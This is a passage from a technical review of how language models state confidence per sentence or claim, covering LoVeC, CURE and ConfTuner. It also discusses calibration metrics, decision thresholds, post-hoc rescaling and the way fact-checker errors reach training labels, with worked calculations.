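The program needs the token probabilities, which the interface Merdjanovska and colleagues used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not provide. Each score should also be a single token. Llama 3 has a single token for 10, but Gemma 2, the other model family in LoVeC, splits numbers into digits. In Gemma 2's output, a 1 may be a complete score or the start of a 10. If 1 has probability 0.70 and a 0 follows it 95% of the time, the score 10 has probability 0.665 and the score 1 only 0.035. A program that used only the first token would assign all 0.70 to the score 1. A scale from 0 to 9 avoids this problem.

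On a scale from 0 to 100, the exact average requires the probabilities of the second digit after every possible first digit. Interfaces usually return them only for the first digit that the model actually wrote. Merdjanovska and colleagues therefore average each position separately:

confidence (%) = Σ 10d × P(first digit = d) + Σ d × P(second digit = d)

The approximation can go wrong near a multiple of ten. Suppose the model is evenly split between 89 and 90 and writes 90. The exact average is 89.5, but after a 9 the second digit is almost certainly 0, so the formula gives 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 80 + 0, or 85. Merdjanovska and colleagues consider the approximation reasonable because the first digit affects the average much more than the second.

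The training method also affects what the spread of probabilities means. Supervised fine-tuning on the fact-checker's grades teaches the model to predict how often each grade follows such a sentence, and the mean of that distribution is the expected grade. Other training methods push the model towards a single score. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, fine-tune a model with a loss that they call the tokenized Brier score:

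loss = Σ q_i × (y − i/N)²

Here q_i is the probability of score i on a scale from 0 to N, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is correct with probability η, the expected loss is:

Σ q_i × [η(1 − η) + (η − i/N)²]

This is a weighted average of the terms in square brackets, so it is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the score closest to η. For η = 0.667 and a scale from 0 to 100, that score is 67. The mode and the mean are then the same, so averaging has no benefit over taking the mode.

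The same reasoning applies to GRPO, because the expected reward is also a weighted average over the tags the model might write. LoVeC's GRPO training penalizes moving too far from the original model, which preserves some of the spread across tags. That spread partly reflects the strength of the penalty, so it is not purely a forecast of the grade. A developer who wants to use the mean should first compare it with the written tag on labeled statements.

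### Whether neighboring scores rank together

Zhang and colleagues examined the true sentence about King's College, Cambridge, and a false one about the AI model MiniGPT4. For each tag position, the table below lists the valid scores among the 15 most probable tokens, from most to least probable.

| Training | True sentence | False sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, 6, 0, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
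| DPO | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 1, 7, 0, 8, 9, 10 |
| SFT | 10, 0, 1, 4, 8, 2, 3, 7, 9, 5, 6 | 0, 10, 1, 4, 2, 3, 8, 7, 5, 6, 9 |

After GRPO, the probabilities decrease on both sides of the most probable score. For the false sentence, they peak at 2 and fall with each step up to 10 and down to 0. Zhang and colleagues describe this ordering as partial after DPO and find hardly any after SFT.

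DPO does better than this description suggests, because its valid scores are in a sensible order for both sentences. For the true sentence, tokens outside the scale, such as 11, 09 and the word "tenth", interrupt that order and push scores 0 to 3 out of the top 15. Zhang and colleagues attribute these tokens to the fact that DPO, unlike GRPO, has no format penalty.

The training signals plausibly explain the differences. The standard SFT loss treats every score other than the target as equally wrong. Each of LoVeC's DPO pairs contrasts the fact-checker's grade with another score chosen at random, so if the grade is 8, the rejected tag is as likely to be 7 as 0. Only the GRPO reward depends directly on how far the tag is from the grade.

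A calibrated model doesn't have to rank the scores in numerical order. A sentence that depends on a single date is usually either right or wrong, so a grade of 10 or 0 may be more likely than a 5. The SFT model's top two scores, 10 and 0, could therefore be a reasonable forecast, although this wouldn't explain why it ranked 4 above 9 for the true sentence. Its most probable score was also appropriate for both sentences (10 for the true one and 0 for the false one).

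The evidence is thin because Zhang and colleagues selected the sentences themselves and did not count how often the scores are in order over a whole test set. A ranking also doesn't show how much probability each score has. If the GRPO model assigns 99% probability to its first choice, the order of the other ten scores has almost no effect on the mean.

### Restricting the tag to valid scores

A program can prevent invalid tags by considering only the valid scores at the tag position. ConfTuner does this to obtain the probabilities for its loss. It takes the logits, which are the raw values that a model computes for each token before converting them into probabilities, and uses only those of the N + 1 valid scores:

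q_i = exp(f_i) / Σ exp(f_j), summed over the valid scores j

Here f_i is the logit of score i. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) applies the same technique to multimodal models' answers, where the next token must be one of a few predefined labels such as A, B, C or D.

Suppose the token 11 has probability 0.30, 9 has 0.28, 8 has 0.22 and 10 has 0.10, with the remaining 0.10 on other invalid tokens. Unrestricted greedy decoding writes 11, which is outside the 0 to 10 scale. Restricted decoding divides the probabilities of the valid scores by their total, 0.60. This gives 0.47 for 9, 0.37 for 8 and 0.17 for 10, so the model writes 9.

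Restricting the output to valid scores preserves the ratios between their probabilities, so it repairs the format but cannot improve their ranking. It can also hide a failure: if the valid scores have a total probability of only 0.02, the model was about to write something else, and the tag means little. The program should therefore record this total and treat tags with a very low total as missing.

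In free-form tagging, the program must also make sure there is a tag position. It could insert the opening marker after every sentence, let the model choose a score and then insert the closing marker. This still takes a single pass, because the model never generates any part of the text twice. However, the program would need to recognize where sentences end, and the period in "Dr." could mislead it. If the model reliably writes the opening marker itself, the program only needs to restrict the next token.

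### Earlier tags as context

In iterative tagging, LoVeC's model sees the tags of all earlier sentences when it rates the next one. One might worry that an early mistake would influence the later tags. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the models without the earlier tags on WildHallu:

| Model | Earlier tags | Brier score | ECE-M | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Visible | 5.7% | 2.5% | 57.0% |
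| GRPO | Hidden | 8.1% | 4.4% | 43.0% |
| DPO | Visible | 6.0% | 5.0% | 60.4% |
| DPO | Hidden | 7.2% | 6.2% | 52.3% |

Every measure got worse for both models, and the GRPO model's Spearman correlation fell by 14 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the earlier tags anchor the model, so that it rates only the current sentence and doesn't reassess the whole text. They recommend keeping the tags visible.

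The loss may have a simpler explanation. Both models learned from texts with a tag after every sentence, so text without tags is unfamiliar to them. According to the formula for this test, the model was also given only the preceding sentence, so some of the loss may come from missing text. A better test would keep the format and replace the earlier tags with wrong ones. If the later tags then changed, that would show that early mistakes spread.

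Elsewhere in their paper, Zhang and colleagues cite this experiment as confirmation that earlier scores do not affect the model's confidence. The results don't support this, since removing the scores made a large difference.

A program should leave the tags in the model's context even if it hides them from the reader. Averaging can produce a mean that is not a valid score, such as 0.385, so the program should store the mean separately and leave the model's own tag, or the nearest valid score, in the text.

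### From a tag to a decision

Let B be the value of showing the reader a true claim, C the cost of showing a false one, and zero the value of leaving a claim out. A claim that is true with probability p has an expected value of:

p × B − (1 − p) × C

The expected value is positive when p is greater than C / (B + C). If a false claim does three times as much harm as a true one does good, then B = 1, C = 3 and the threshold is 0.75. In the answer on Stiff Person Syndrome, this threshold keeps the three true sentences tagged 8, 8 and 9. It removes both false sentences, but also the true one about diagnosis, which is tagged 7. Its tag gives that sentence an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3, or −0.2, so removing it was the right decision given the information available to the program.

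The table gives the results for the medical answer and for the legal answer on *Daubert*, with B = 1 and C = 3.

| Cutoff | Medical: true / false sentences kept | Medical: total value | Legal: true / false sentences kept | Legal: total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 / 2 | −2 | 4 / 2 | −2 |
| 0.60 | 4 / 0 | 4 | 4 / 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 / 0 | 3 | 4 / 1 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 1 / 0 | 1 | 4 / 0 | 4 |

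If the tags are calibrated, 0.75 is the best threshold the program can choose without the labels, even though it isn't the best for either answer in hindsight. If only 60% of the statements tagged 8 are true, keeping them loses 0.6 per statement on average (0.6 − 0.4 × 3), even if the tags rank statements well. A developer should therefore measure the share of true statements at each tag value on labeled data and apply the threshold to that share.

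The choice between mode and mean can change the decision. With B = 2 and C = 1, the threshold is 0.33. In the earlier example of four possible scores, the program removes the claim if it uses the mode, 0.20, and keeps it if it uses the mean, 0.385.

A third option is to check the claim against outside evidence. Suppose a check always reveals the truth but subtracts k from the value, and the program then shows the claim only if it is true. The expected value is p × B − k. Checking is better than removing the claim when p is above k / B, and better than showing it unchecked when p is below 1 − k / C. With B = 1, C = 3 and k = 0.5, the program should check claims with a confidence between 0.50 and 0.83. In the medical answer, it would check the sentences tagged 7, 8 and 8, show the one tagged 9 and remove those tagged 2 and 4.

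Few distinct scores also mean few possible cutoffs. On SST-2, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values and gave more than half of its answers exactly 95%. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers left an accuracy of 97.9%. Reaching at least 98% meant moving to the next cutoff, which rejected 39.7%. Averaging over the digits produced 630 distinct values, and rejecting 28.1% was then enough to reach that target.

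Removing a sentence from finished prose can damage the rest. The next sentence may begin with an "it" that refers to something no longer there. The model also wrote the later sentences with the removed one in its context, so they may build on its mistake. A list of separate claims is easier to filter.

### CURE's trade-off between accuracy and recall

CURE, the system from Liu and Wang that lists atomic claims, keeps only the claims with a confidence of at least τ and turns those into prose. The main experiments use τ = 0.8. By the formula above, this cutoff suits a reader for whom a false claim does four times as much harm as a true one does good.

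Following a prompt, the model selects the claims and writes the answer from them. If no claim qualifies, it gives a brief answer that expresses its uncertainty. The prompt admits only claims with confidence above the threshold, whereas the formula in the paper also admits claims exactly at the threshold. This difference matters when a model often writes round values such as 0.8, which can equal the threshold. An ordinary program could make the comparison more reliably and leave only the writing to the model.

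CURE has a second setting, ε, which affects training. In the final stage, the reward for an output in the required format is:

reward = Σ (z_k − ε)

Here z_k is 1 if claim k is true and 0 if it is false. With ε = 0.6, the value in the main experiments, each true claim adds 0.4 and each false one subtracts 0.6. A claim that is true with probability p adds p − ε on average, so making it raises the expected reward only if p is above ε. The penalty ε is therefore also a threshold, but it influences which claims the model makes in the first place. At ε = 0, another claim never reduces the reward, so the model has an incentive to make as many as possible. At ε = 1, a true claim adds nothing and a false one subtracts 1, so the model has no incentive to make more claims than it needs to meet the format and relevance requirements.

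Liu and Wang report that, with ε = 0.6 and τ = 0.8, 84.4% of CURE's claims were true on FactBench, 90.2% on LongFact and 65.9% on biographies. L2RF, which uses reinforcement learning to improve factual precision, detail and relevance but doesn't state confidence, reached 77.1%, 79.4% and 47.1%. If the 65.9% refers to the claims that passed the filter, CURE was overconfident on biographies, because at least 80% of those claims would be true if its confidence were calibrated.

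Liu and Wang then varied both settings, with ε from 0 to 1 and τ from 0 to 0.8. They measured recall, the share of a reference set of facts that the answer covers, on a fourth benchmark, FactRBench. Raising τ made the answers more accurate but reduced recall, and users can adjust τ without retraining the model. Changing ε shifted the whole curve of accuracy against recall. The best curve was at ε = 0.6, while ε = 1.0 made the model too cautious and reduced recall. Liu and Wang report that CURE did better than its base model and L2RF in "all viable configurations", though they don't define "viable".

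These results appear as curves without a table of values, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size. The accuracy on the curves is an average over FactBench, LongFact and biographies, while the recall comes from FactRBench, so a point on a curve doesn't describe the accuracy and recall of the same answers. Before choosing τ for a particular use, a developer would have to measure both on one set of questions from that use.

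## Asking by prompt alone, and why the raw values are poor

The easiest way to get confidence tags is to ask for them in the prompt. The model has had no training in stating confidence, and each tag adds only a few tokens. In LoVeC, Zhang and colleagues prompt the model to answer accurately and put a tag from 0 to 10 after each sentence. The prompt defines 0 as likely wrong and 10 as very likely right.

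Two baselines rely on prompting alone. "Vanilla" is the original model, prompted directly. "Verb-Conf" uses a separate query that shows the model a finished sentence, with the whole paragraph as context, and asks for a score from 0 to 10. The table gives the results on WildHallu, on biographies (Bios) and on PopQA, a set of questions about people, cities, films and companies. Values are percentages, in the order Brier score, ECE-M, Spearman correlation.

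| Model | Dataset | Vanilla | Verb-Conf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | WildHallu | 10.8 / 6.0 / 9.1 | 20.3 / 22.1 / 13.4 |
| | Bios | 20.9 / 24.1 / 1.2 | 21.2 / 25.3 / 10.8 |
| | PopQA | 21.7 / 23.7 / 4.9 | 18.8 / 22.1 / 18.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | WildHallu | 22.5 / 26.3 / 28.9 | 18.5 / 19.2 / 35.1 |
| | Bios | 24.5 / 28.8 / 35.5 | 18.0 / 19.0 / 39.5 |
| | PopQA | 24.0 / 27.7 / 23.7 | 19.5 / 20.0 / 36.2 |

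Llama's ECE-M of 6.0% on WildHallu is the only good calibration figure in the table, and it is probably luck, since nearly constant tags can happen to be close to a dataset's average grade. On the other two datasets its ECE-M is about 24%. Its Spearman correlation on Bios is 1.2%, so the tags there give almost no information about which sentences are true.

The separate query improved the ranking in all six comparisons, but it improved calibration consistently only for Gemma. Even Gemma's best correlation using that query, 39.5%, leaves many false sentences with higher scores than true ones.

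### Top scores for nearly every answer

Saenko, Gajjar and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Confidence Estimation in Telco LLMs via Twin-Pass CoT-Ensembling*, tested same-pass confidence in three sizes of Google's Gemma-3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) on multiple-choice telecommunications questions. They prompted each model for reasoning, an answer, a question category and a confidence rating from 1 to 5, all in one output. Gemma-3-4B rated essentially every answer 4 or 5, whether it was right or wrong.

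Their remedy has two stages. In the first, the model writes its reasoning and an answer. In the second, the same model gets the question, the reasoning and the answer back, lists one or two assumptions in the reasoning, checks whether they lead to the answer, and gives a rating from 1 to 5. The program samples this rating several times and takes the mean. (Means such as 3.33 and 4.25 suggest three or four ratings per answer.)

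| Questions | Gemma-3 model | Error rate | ECE, same pass | ECE, mean of separate ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleQnA (general telecoms) | 4B | 0.315 | 0.400 | 0.108 |
| | 12B | 0.315 | 0.314 | 0.244 |
| | 27B | 0.257 | 0.255 | 0.172 |
| ORANBench (open radio networks) | 4B | 0.307 | 0.800 | 0.093 |
| | 12B | 0.323 | 0.318 | 0.249 |
| | 27B | 0.253 | 0.252 | 0.208 |
| srsRANBench (5G software) | 4B | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.108 |
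| | 12B | 0.196 | 0.191 | 0.107 |
| | 27B | 0.247 | 0.243 | 0.168 |

A model that always states 100% confidence has an ECE equal to its error rate. In seven of the nine rows, the same-pass ECE is within 0.005 of the error rate, so these models behaved almost exactly as if they had stated 100% confidence in every answer.

The ECE of 0.800 for the smallest model on ORANBench doesn't fit this pattern and is hard to reconcile with the reported scores. Saenko and colleagues don't explain how they turn a score from 1 to 5 into a probability. If 5 means 1.0 and 4 means 0.75, a model with 69.3% accuracy that only gives 4s and 5s cannot have an ECE above 0.48, even if it gives every wrong answer a 5 and every right one a 4. The study's headline result, an 88% reduction in ECE, comes from this row. If the same-pass ECE had equaled the error rate, as it does in most other rows, the reduction would have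 been about 70%. For the two larger models, the reduction ranged from 17% to 44%.

The separate ratings are also less useful for filtering answers than the ECE suggests. Saenko and colleagues recommend accepting answers automatically when the mean rating is at least 4.5. In that group, 73% of the 12B model's answers and 78% of the 27B model's were right, compared with about 70% and 74% across all questions. The filter therefore raises accuracy by only three or four percentage points. Low ratings were more informative for the 12B model, whose answers with a mean below 3 were right at most 44% of the time.

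In one printed example of the remedy, Gemma expanded the acronym CSAT as "Coexistence Support for Access Technologies" and gave this a confidence of 5. The separate ratings averaged 1.66, which was appropriately low for a wrong answer. But the reason given in the critique, that CSAT means only customer satisfaction and has no technical meaning in cellular networks, was also wrong. In those networks, it stands for carrier-sensing adaptive transmission, a way for LTE and Wi-Fi to share a channel.

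Saenko and colleagues attribute the high same-pass scores to confirmation bias, in which a model that has just written an answer justifies it instead of evaluating it critically. Their experiment cannot isolate this cause because the remedy changes the query, adds an instruction to criticize and averages several samples at the same time. The untrained models that Li and colleagues tested for CoCA also provide evidence against confirmation bias as a full explanation. They were just as overconfident, even though they stated their confidence before the answer, when there was nothing yet to justify.

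### High confidence at any accuracy

Those models are three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, answered 13.79% of the mathematics questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.77. Its Brier score was 0.73, but it would have scored about 0.12 if it had given every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy.

If a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE is simply its mean confidence minus its accuracy. Adding accuracy and ECE therefore gives an estimate of how confident the model was on average:

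| Model size | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Mathematics | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 3B | Mathematics | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| 7B | Mathematics | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| 7B | Factual questions | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 7B | Code | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.57 |

Accuracy varies from 14% to 77%, while the estimated mean confidence stays between 0.88 and 0.99. The larger model has a better ECE on mathematics because it gets more answers right, not because it is less confident.

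The size of a small model's calibration error does not carry over to a frontier model, though the habit of always stating high confidence may. Suppose a model states 95% every time. If it is right on 14% of questions, its ECE is 0.81. If it is right on 90%, its ECE is 0.05, which looks excellent, but the AUROC is 0.5 in both cases. A stronger model can therefore seem well calibrated on an easy benchmark and still be poorly calibrated on the hard questions, where users most need the confidence tag.

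The evidence suggests that stated confidence is often poor in larger models too. In ConfidenceBench, several frontier models had worse Brier scores than the random-guessing baseline. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, the same as a model that is always certain and gets 36.7% of its answers wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* also found a low AUROC for stated confidence in GPT-4o, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model and Gemma 3 27B. These models are older than today's best, so the results show that scale alone did not solve the problem, but they don't show how large it is now. A developer who plans to use a current model without further training should test its stated confidence on questions of the intended difficulty.

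### Confidence wording as style

People express confidence for many reasons besides how likely they are to be right. A model trained on their text could learn where phrases such as "95% sure" usually appear without learning how often such claims are true.

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2023) found that models asked for a confidence value were usually too confident and tended to choose multiples of five, as people do. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that stated confidence was typically better calibrated than token probabilities in the chat models of the time, but it could still be badly calibrated. Both papers tested models that are now long out of date.

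Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, studied how models process confidence wording. They took a factual statement, such as one about where the Baloch politician Balach Marri died, and wrote a version for each possible answer. The model's answer was the version it gave the highest probability, and its confidence was that version's share of the total probability. They then added "possibly", "certainly" or "I'm x% confident that" to every version, with x set to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100.

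If a model treated these words as information about certainty, "possibly" and "I'm 0% confident" should have weakened its preference among the answers, and "certainly" should have strengthened it. "Possibly" reduced overconfidence fairly consistently. The percentages had smaller effects that varied from model to model. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, "certainly" lowered confidence instead of raising it.

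Kissling and colleagues suggest that phrases with percentages are rare in training text, so models have had little chance to learn what these phrases imply. This is only indirect support for the idea that confidence wording is mostly style, because the models were reading confidence phrases rather than choosing them. None of the models had more than 12 billion parameters, either. The stronger evidence is that the Qwen2.5 models' confidence stayed nearly constant despite large changes in accuracy.

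### Reward training and sharper probabilities

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, blame the last stage of training, in which reinforcement learning rewards a model for good outputs. Their argument can be put as a small calculation. Suppose that for a certain kind of input, label A is right 70% of the time and label B 30%, and that the model gives A probability p. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the cross-entropy loss:

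−0.7 × log p − 0.3 × log(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 0.7, so the model's probability ends up matching the frequency in the data. With a reward of 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is:

0.7 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4 × p

This keeps rising until p = 1, where the model always chooses A, so training pushes the model towards certainty in A even though A is wrong 30% of the time. A penalty for moving away from the original model slows this but doesn't change the direction. Xie and colleagues argue that DPO has a similar effect, because it widens the gap between a preferred and a rejected output without setting a target for the probability of either.

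They measured five open models on seven tasks. For classification, the confidence was the probability of the chosen label, normalized over all valid labels. For open answers, they asked the model in a second query whether its answer was correct and used:

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The models ranked their answers fairly well, with average AUROCs from 0.749 to 0.810, but their average ECEs ranged from 0.111 to 0.256. Confidence stayed close to 0 where accuracy was low, then jumped to nearly 1 once accuracy passed a certain level, as sharpening would produce.

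Xie and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, in three ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, but GRPO and DPO made the confidence less reliable. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the test, so the gain may be smaller on new tasks.

These results concern token probabilities, not written confidence, which Li and colleagues' experiments address more directly. When they trained the smallest Qwen2.5 model with a reward for correct answers only, its mathematics accuracy rose from 14% to 31% and its ECE fell from 0.77 to 0.62. Mean confidence, estimated as before, barely changed, going from 0.91 to 0.93 for this model and from 0.96 to 0.97 for the 7B model. Rewarding accuracy did not remove the models' overconfidence, but it did not noticeably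 add to it either. The starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so an earlier training stage may still be partly responsible for the overconfidence.

Reinforcement learning does not have to cause overconfidence either. The calculation assumes a reward that ignores the stated confidence, but LoVeC's reward depends on the confidence tag, and its GRPO-trained models are better calibrated than its supervised ones.

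### Information that the number leaves out

A model might also have a useful internal signal of confidence but report it badly. *Causal Evidence* tests this by comparing two measures of confidence on 1,000 four-option factual questions. The first is the probability of the chosen option, calibrated on separate questions. For the second, the model is shown its own answer in a new query and picks one of ten confidence classes, from "no chance" to "almost certain". They correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4.

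The researchers then let the models decline to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, mainly those where its token probabilities had shown low confidence. In all four models, adding stated confidence improved predictions of when the model would decline. The stated value therefore reflects something that also affects the model's behavior.

An intervention on Gemma 3 27B showed that the model's internal confidence signal affects whether it answers a question. The researchers subtracted the model's average internal activations over 25 low-confidence questions from its average over 25 high-confidence ones. Adding this difference to the activations during new questions made the model more willing to answer, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The model declined 66.5% of questions at the strongest subtraction and 7.0% at the strongest addition.

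They also fitted linear models to predict each confidence measure from the activations just before the answer. These models explained 58% of the variance in the token-based confidence and 39% in the stated confidence. Adding either measure to the activations did little to improve the prediction of the other. The researchers conclude that both measures are "lossy readouts" of a richer internal state.

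In Gemma, the activations predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 of the token-based confidence. They explained how confident the model would be much better than whether it was right. Better confidence reporting could recover some lost information, particularly in models whose token probabilities rank answers well, but it cannot reveal knowledge that the model lacks. The stated confidence came from a separate query, so the experiment does not show how much information a tag in the same pass would lose.

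### Correcting the scale afterwards

A developer can correct systematic overconfidence, whatever its cause, without changing the model. The developer groups a set of labeled statements, kept out of the final test, by tag and computes the share of true statements in each group. The program then reports that share in place of the tag. If 60% of the statements tagged 9 are true, it reports a tag of 9 as 0.60. If the labels are graded, it uses the mean grade instead.

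Suppose a model uses only three tags on 1,000 statements:

| Tag | Statements | True | Value to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 280 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 500 | 300 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |

On these statements, the correction has the following effect. The last column is a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy of 62%.

| | Raw tags | Corrected values | Always 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
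| ECE | 0.310 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Brier score | 0.325 | 0.228 | 0.236 |
| AUROC | 0.589 | 0.589 | 0.500 |

Correcting the tags eliminates the ECE and lowers the Brier score by 0.097, which is exactly the reliability error of the raw tags. But the corrected score is only 0.008 better than that of the constant prediction, because the raw tags contained little information about individual statements.

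The AUROC stays the same because it depends only on how the statements rank, and a strictly increasing correction preserves that ranking. A false statement tagged 10 still ranks above a true one tagged 8, though their values are now 0.70 and 0.40. Two statements with the same tag also get the same new value, so no map can separate the 280 true statements tagged 10 from the 120 false ones.

The correction can still change many decisions. With the threshold of 0.75 from the earlier example, a program that uses the raw tags accepts all 1,000 statements, including 380 false ones. With the corrected values, it accepts none. Rejecting them all is the right choice under the penalties assumed in that example, but it leaves the user without an answer.

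In real data, the share of true statements may not rise with every step up in the tag. Suppose 39 of 60 statements tagged 8 are true (65%), but only 300 of 500 tagged 9 are (60%). With so few 8s, the reversal is probably due to chance. Isotonic regression, a standard method for fitting a map that never decreases, merges such neighbors and assigns both tags 339/560, or 0.61. Merging creates ties, which can change the AUROC slightly, but it cannot reverse the order of any pair.

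Temperature scaling, which *Causal Evidence* applies to token probabilities, divides a model's logits by a constant chosen on separate data. This is guaranteed to leave the AUROC unchanged only when there are two options, although the paper describes the AUROC as unaffected. For example, if one question has option probabilities of 0.51, 0.49, 0 and 0, and another has 0.46, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18, halving the temperature changes the top probabilities to 0.52 and 0.69, which reverses the two answers' ranking by confidence. A map applied directly to a written tag doesn't have this complication.

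How well a correction works depends on how closely the labeled statements used to fit it resemble the statements it is later applied to. Li and colleagues' untrained 7B model was nearly certain of its answers on code and was right 77% of the time. A correction fitted on code would turn near-certainty into about 0.77, but the same model was right only 30% of the time on factual questions. Llama's ECE-M of 6% on WildHallu and 24% on biographies suggests the same problem. A developer therefore has to refit the correction for each new kind of question and whenever the model or the prompt changes.

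## Labelling statements and training on corrected examples

Rescaling cannot make the tags rank statements better, so the model has to learn from correctly tagged examples which of its own statements are doubtful. To make these examples, the developer has the model answer many questions, splits the answers into statements and retrieves evidence on each topic. A fact-checker checks each statement against the evidence and labels it, and a program writes the labels into the text as tags. The developer then trains the model on the tagged text.

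The answers should come from the model itself so that they contain the mistakes it makes. Nearly every sentence of a good encyclopedia article would get a 10, and a model trained on such text would write 10 everywhere.

### LoVeC's data and fact-checker

Zhang and colleagues trained two open models, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-9B-It, on paragraphs about the 7,919 entities in WildHallu. They divided the entities 8:1:1 into training, development and test sets, which left 792 for testing. Dividing by entity keeps sentences about the same person or company from appearing in both the training and test sets. They used the biographies and PopQA for testing only.

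WildHallu comes with the top ten Google results for each entity, and the other two datasets come with Wikipedia pages, so training required no searching. OpenAI's GPT-4o received this evidence along with an answer's sentences, analysed the details in each sentence, and then graded it from 0 to 10. A 10 requires every fact to be verifiably accurate, 7 to 9 allows minor issues, and 1 to 3 means several key inaccuracies.

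To check these grades, two annotators with master's degrees in computer science graded 312 sentences from 50 answers, following the same instructions. The Spearman correlation was 0.91 between the two annotators and 0.88 between GPT-4o and their average, so GPT-4o ranked the sentences nearly as people did. However, a rank correlation ignores the scale of the grades. If GPT-4o had halved every grade, the correlation would be the same, but a model trained on those grades would learn tags half as high as they should be. Zhang and colleagues do not report the average gap between GPT-4o's grades and the annotators', which would be more informative for calibration.

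### Claims checked against search results

In CURE, Liu and Wang label atomic claims with VeriScore, a pipeline that extracts claims from a text and checks them against search results. CURE's output is already a list of claims, so they skip the extraction step. Each claim gets a correctness label of 1 or 0.

The binary label doesn't fit a claim that the search results neither confirm nor refute. If such claims count as false in the test, CURE's training examples are overconfident, because they give these claims a target confidence of about 0.5. LoVeC's grading instructions don't cover missing evidence, so GPT-4o must grade these claims some other way, perhaps from its own knowledge.

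### What a graded label does to the tag

Take two groups of ten sentences. In group A, seven sentences are entirely true and three are entirely false, with grades of 10 and 0. In group B, each sentence has one wrong detail and a grade of 7. The model can recognize the group but cannot tell the sentences within a group apart. The best tag under squared error is the average label:

| | Group A | Group B |
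|---|---|---|
| Best tag with graded labels | 7 | 7 |
| Brier score of that tag | 0.21 | 0 |
| Best tag with binary labels (true only if every detail is) | 7 | 0 |
| Brier score of that tag | 0.21 | 0 |

With graded labels, the tag doesn't distinguish the two groups. A program that accepts tags of 7 and above would accept all of group B, even though every sentence in it contains an error. With binary labels, the program would reject all of group B, including the parts that are correct.

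Graded labels also tend to produce lower Brier scores, because grades in the middle of the scale vary less than ones and zeros with the same average. So comparing LoVeC's Brier score of 0.057 for the GRPO-trained Llama on WildHallu with CURE's 0.195 on FactBench doesn't show which system has better confidence values.

### How the fact-checker's errors reach the tags

Suppose a fact-checker marks 95% of true statements as true, but also 20% of false ones. For statements that are true with probability p, the share that it marks as true is:

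0.95 × p + 0.20 × (1 − p)

A model that learns these labels perfectly will state that share as its confidence:

| Real probability | Confidence learned |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 0.91 |

The damage is greatest for the statements that most need a low tag. Testing with the same fact-checker would not reveal it, because the model's confidence matches the fact-checker's labels exactly, giving an ECE of zero. Zhang and colleagues use GPT-4o's grades both to train their SFT and DPO models and to test them, so their scores measure agreement with GPT-4o. Only the comparison with the two annotators involves human judgment.

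Real errors are rarely spread this evenly. For example, a fact-checker might grade a true sentence about where a little-known composer studied as 3 because none of the ten search results mentions it. One such label does little harm. If the fact-checker routinely does this with obscure people, the model learns to assign low confidence to true statements about them, and its tags come to predict whether a search would confirm a statement.

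### Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected tags

For SFT, the program adds the fact-checker's grade as a tag after each sentence, and the model learns to reproduce the whole text, including the tags. Zhang and colleagues first trained every model this way for one epoch (one pass through the training data) to teach the format. They then trained each model for a second epoch with SFT, DPO or GRPO, so the SFT model had two epochs on the same kind of example. They updated less than 1% of the parameters using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model.

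SFT greatly improved Llama's ranking of sentences but left the model severely overconfident. On PopQA, Gemma was more poorly calibrated after SFT than with prompting alone, with the Brier score rising from 24.0% to 25.8% and the ECE-M from 27.7% to 32.6%.

One possible reason is that the scores are a small part of the text. Llama's answers have about 134 words and, in the annotated sample, about six sentences, so there is roughly one score for every 30 tokens. Most of the SFT loss comes from the prose, which the model could already write.

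Greedy decoding could also contribute. If similar sentences get a 10 in 60% of cases and a 3 in 40%, a model that has learned these frequencies perfectly gives 10 a probability of 0.6. With greedy decoding it therefore always writes 10, even though the average grade is 7.2.

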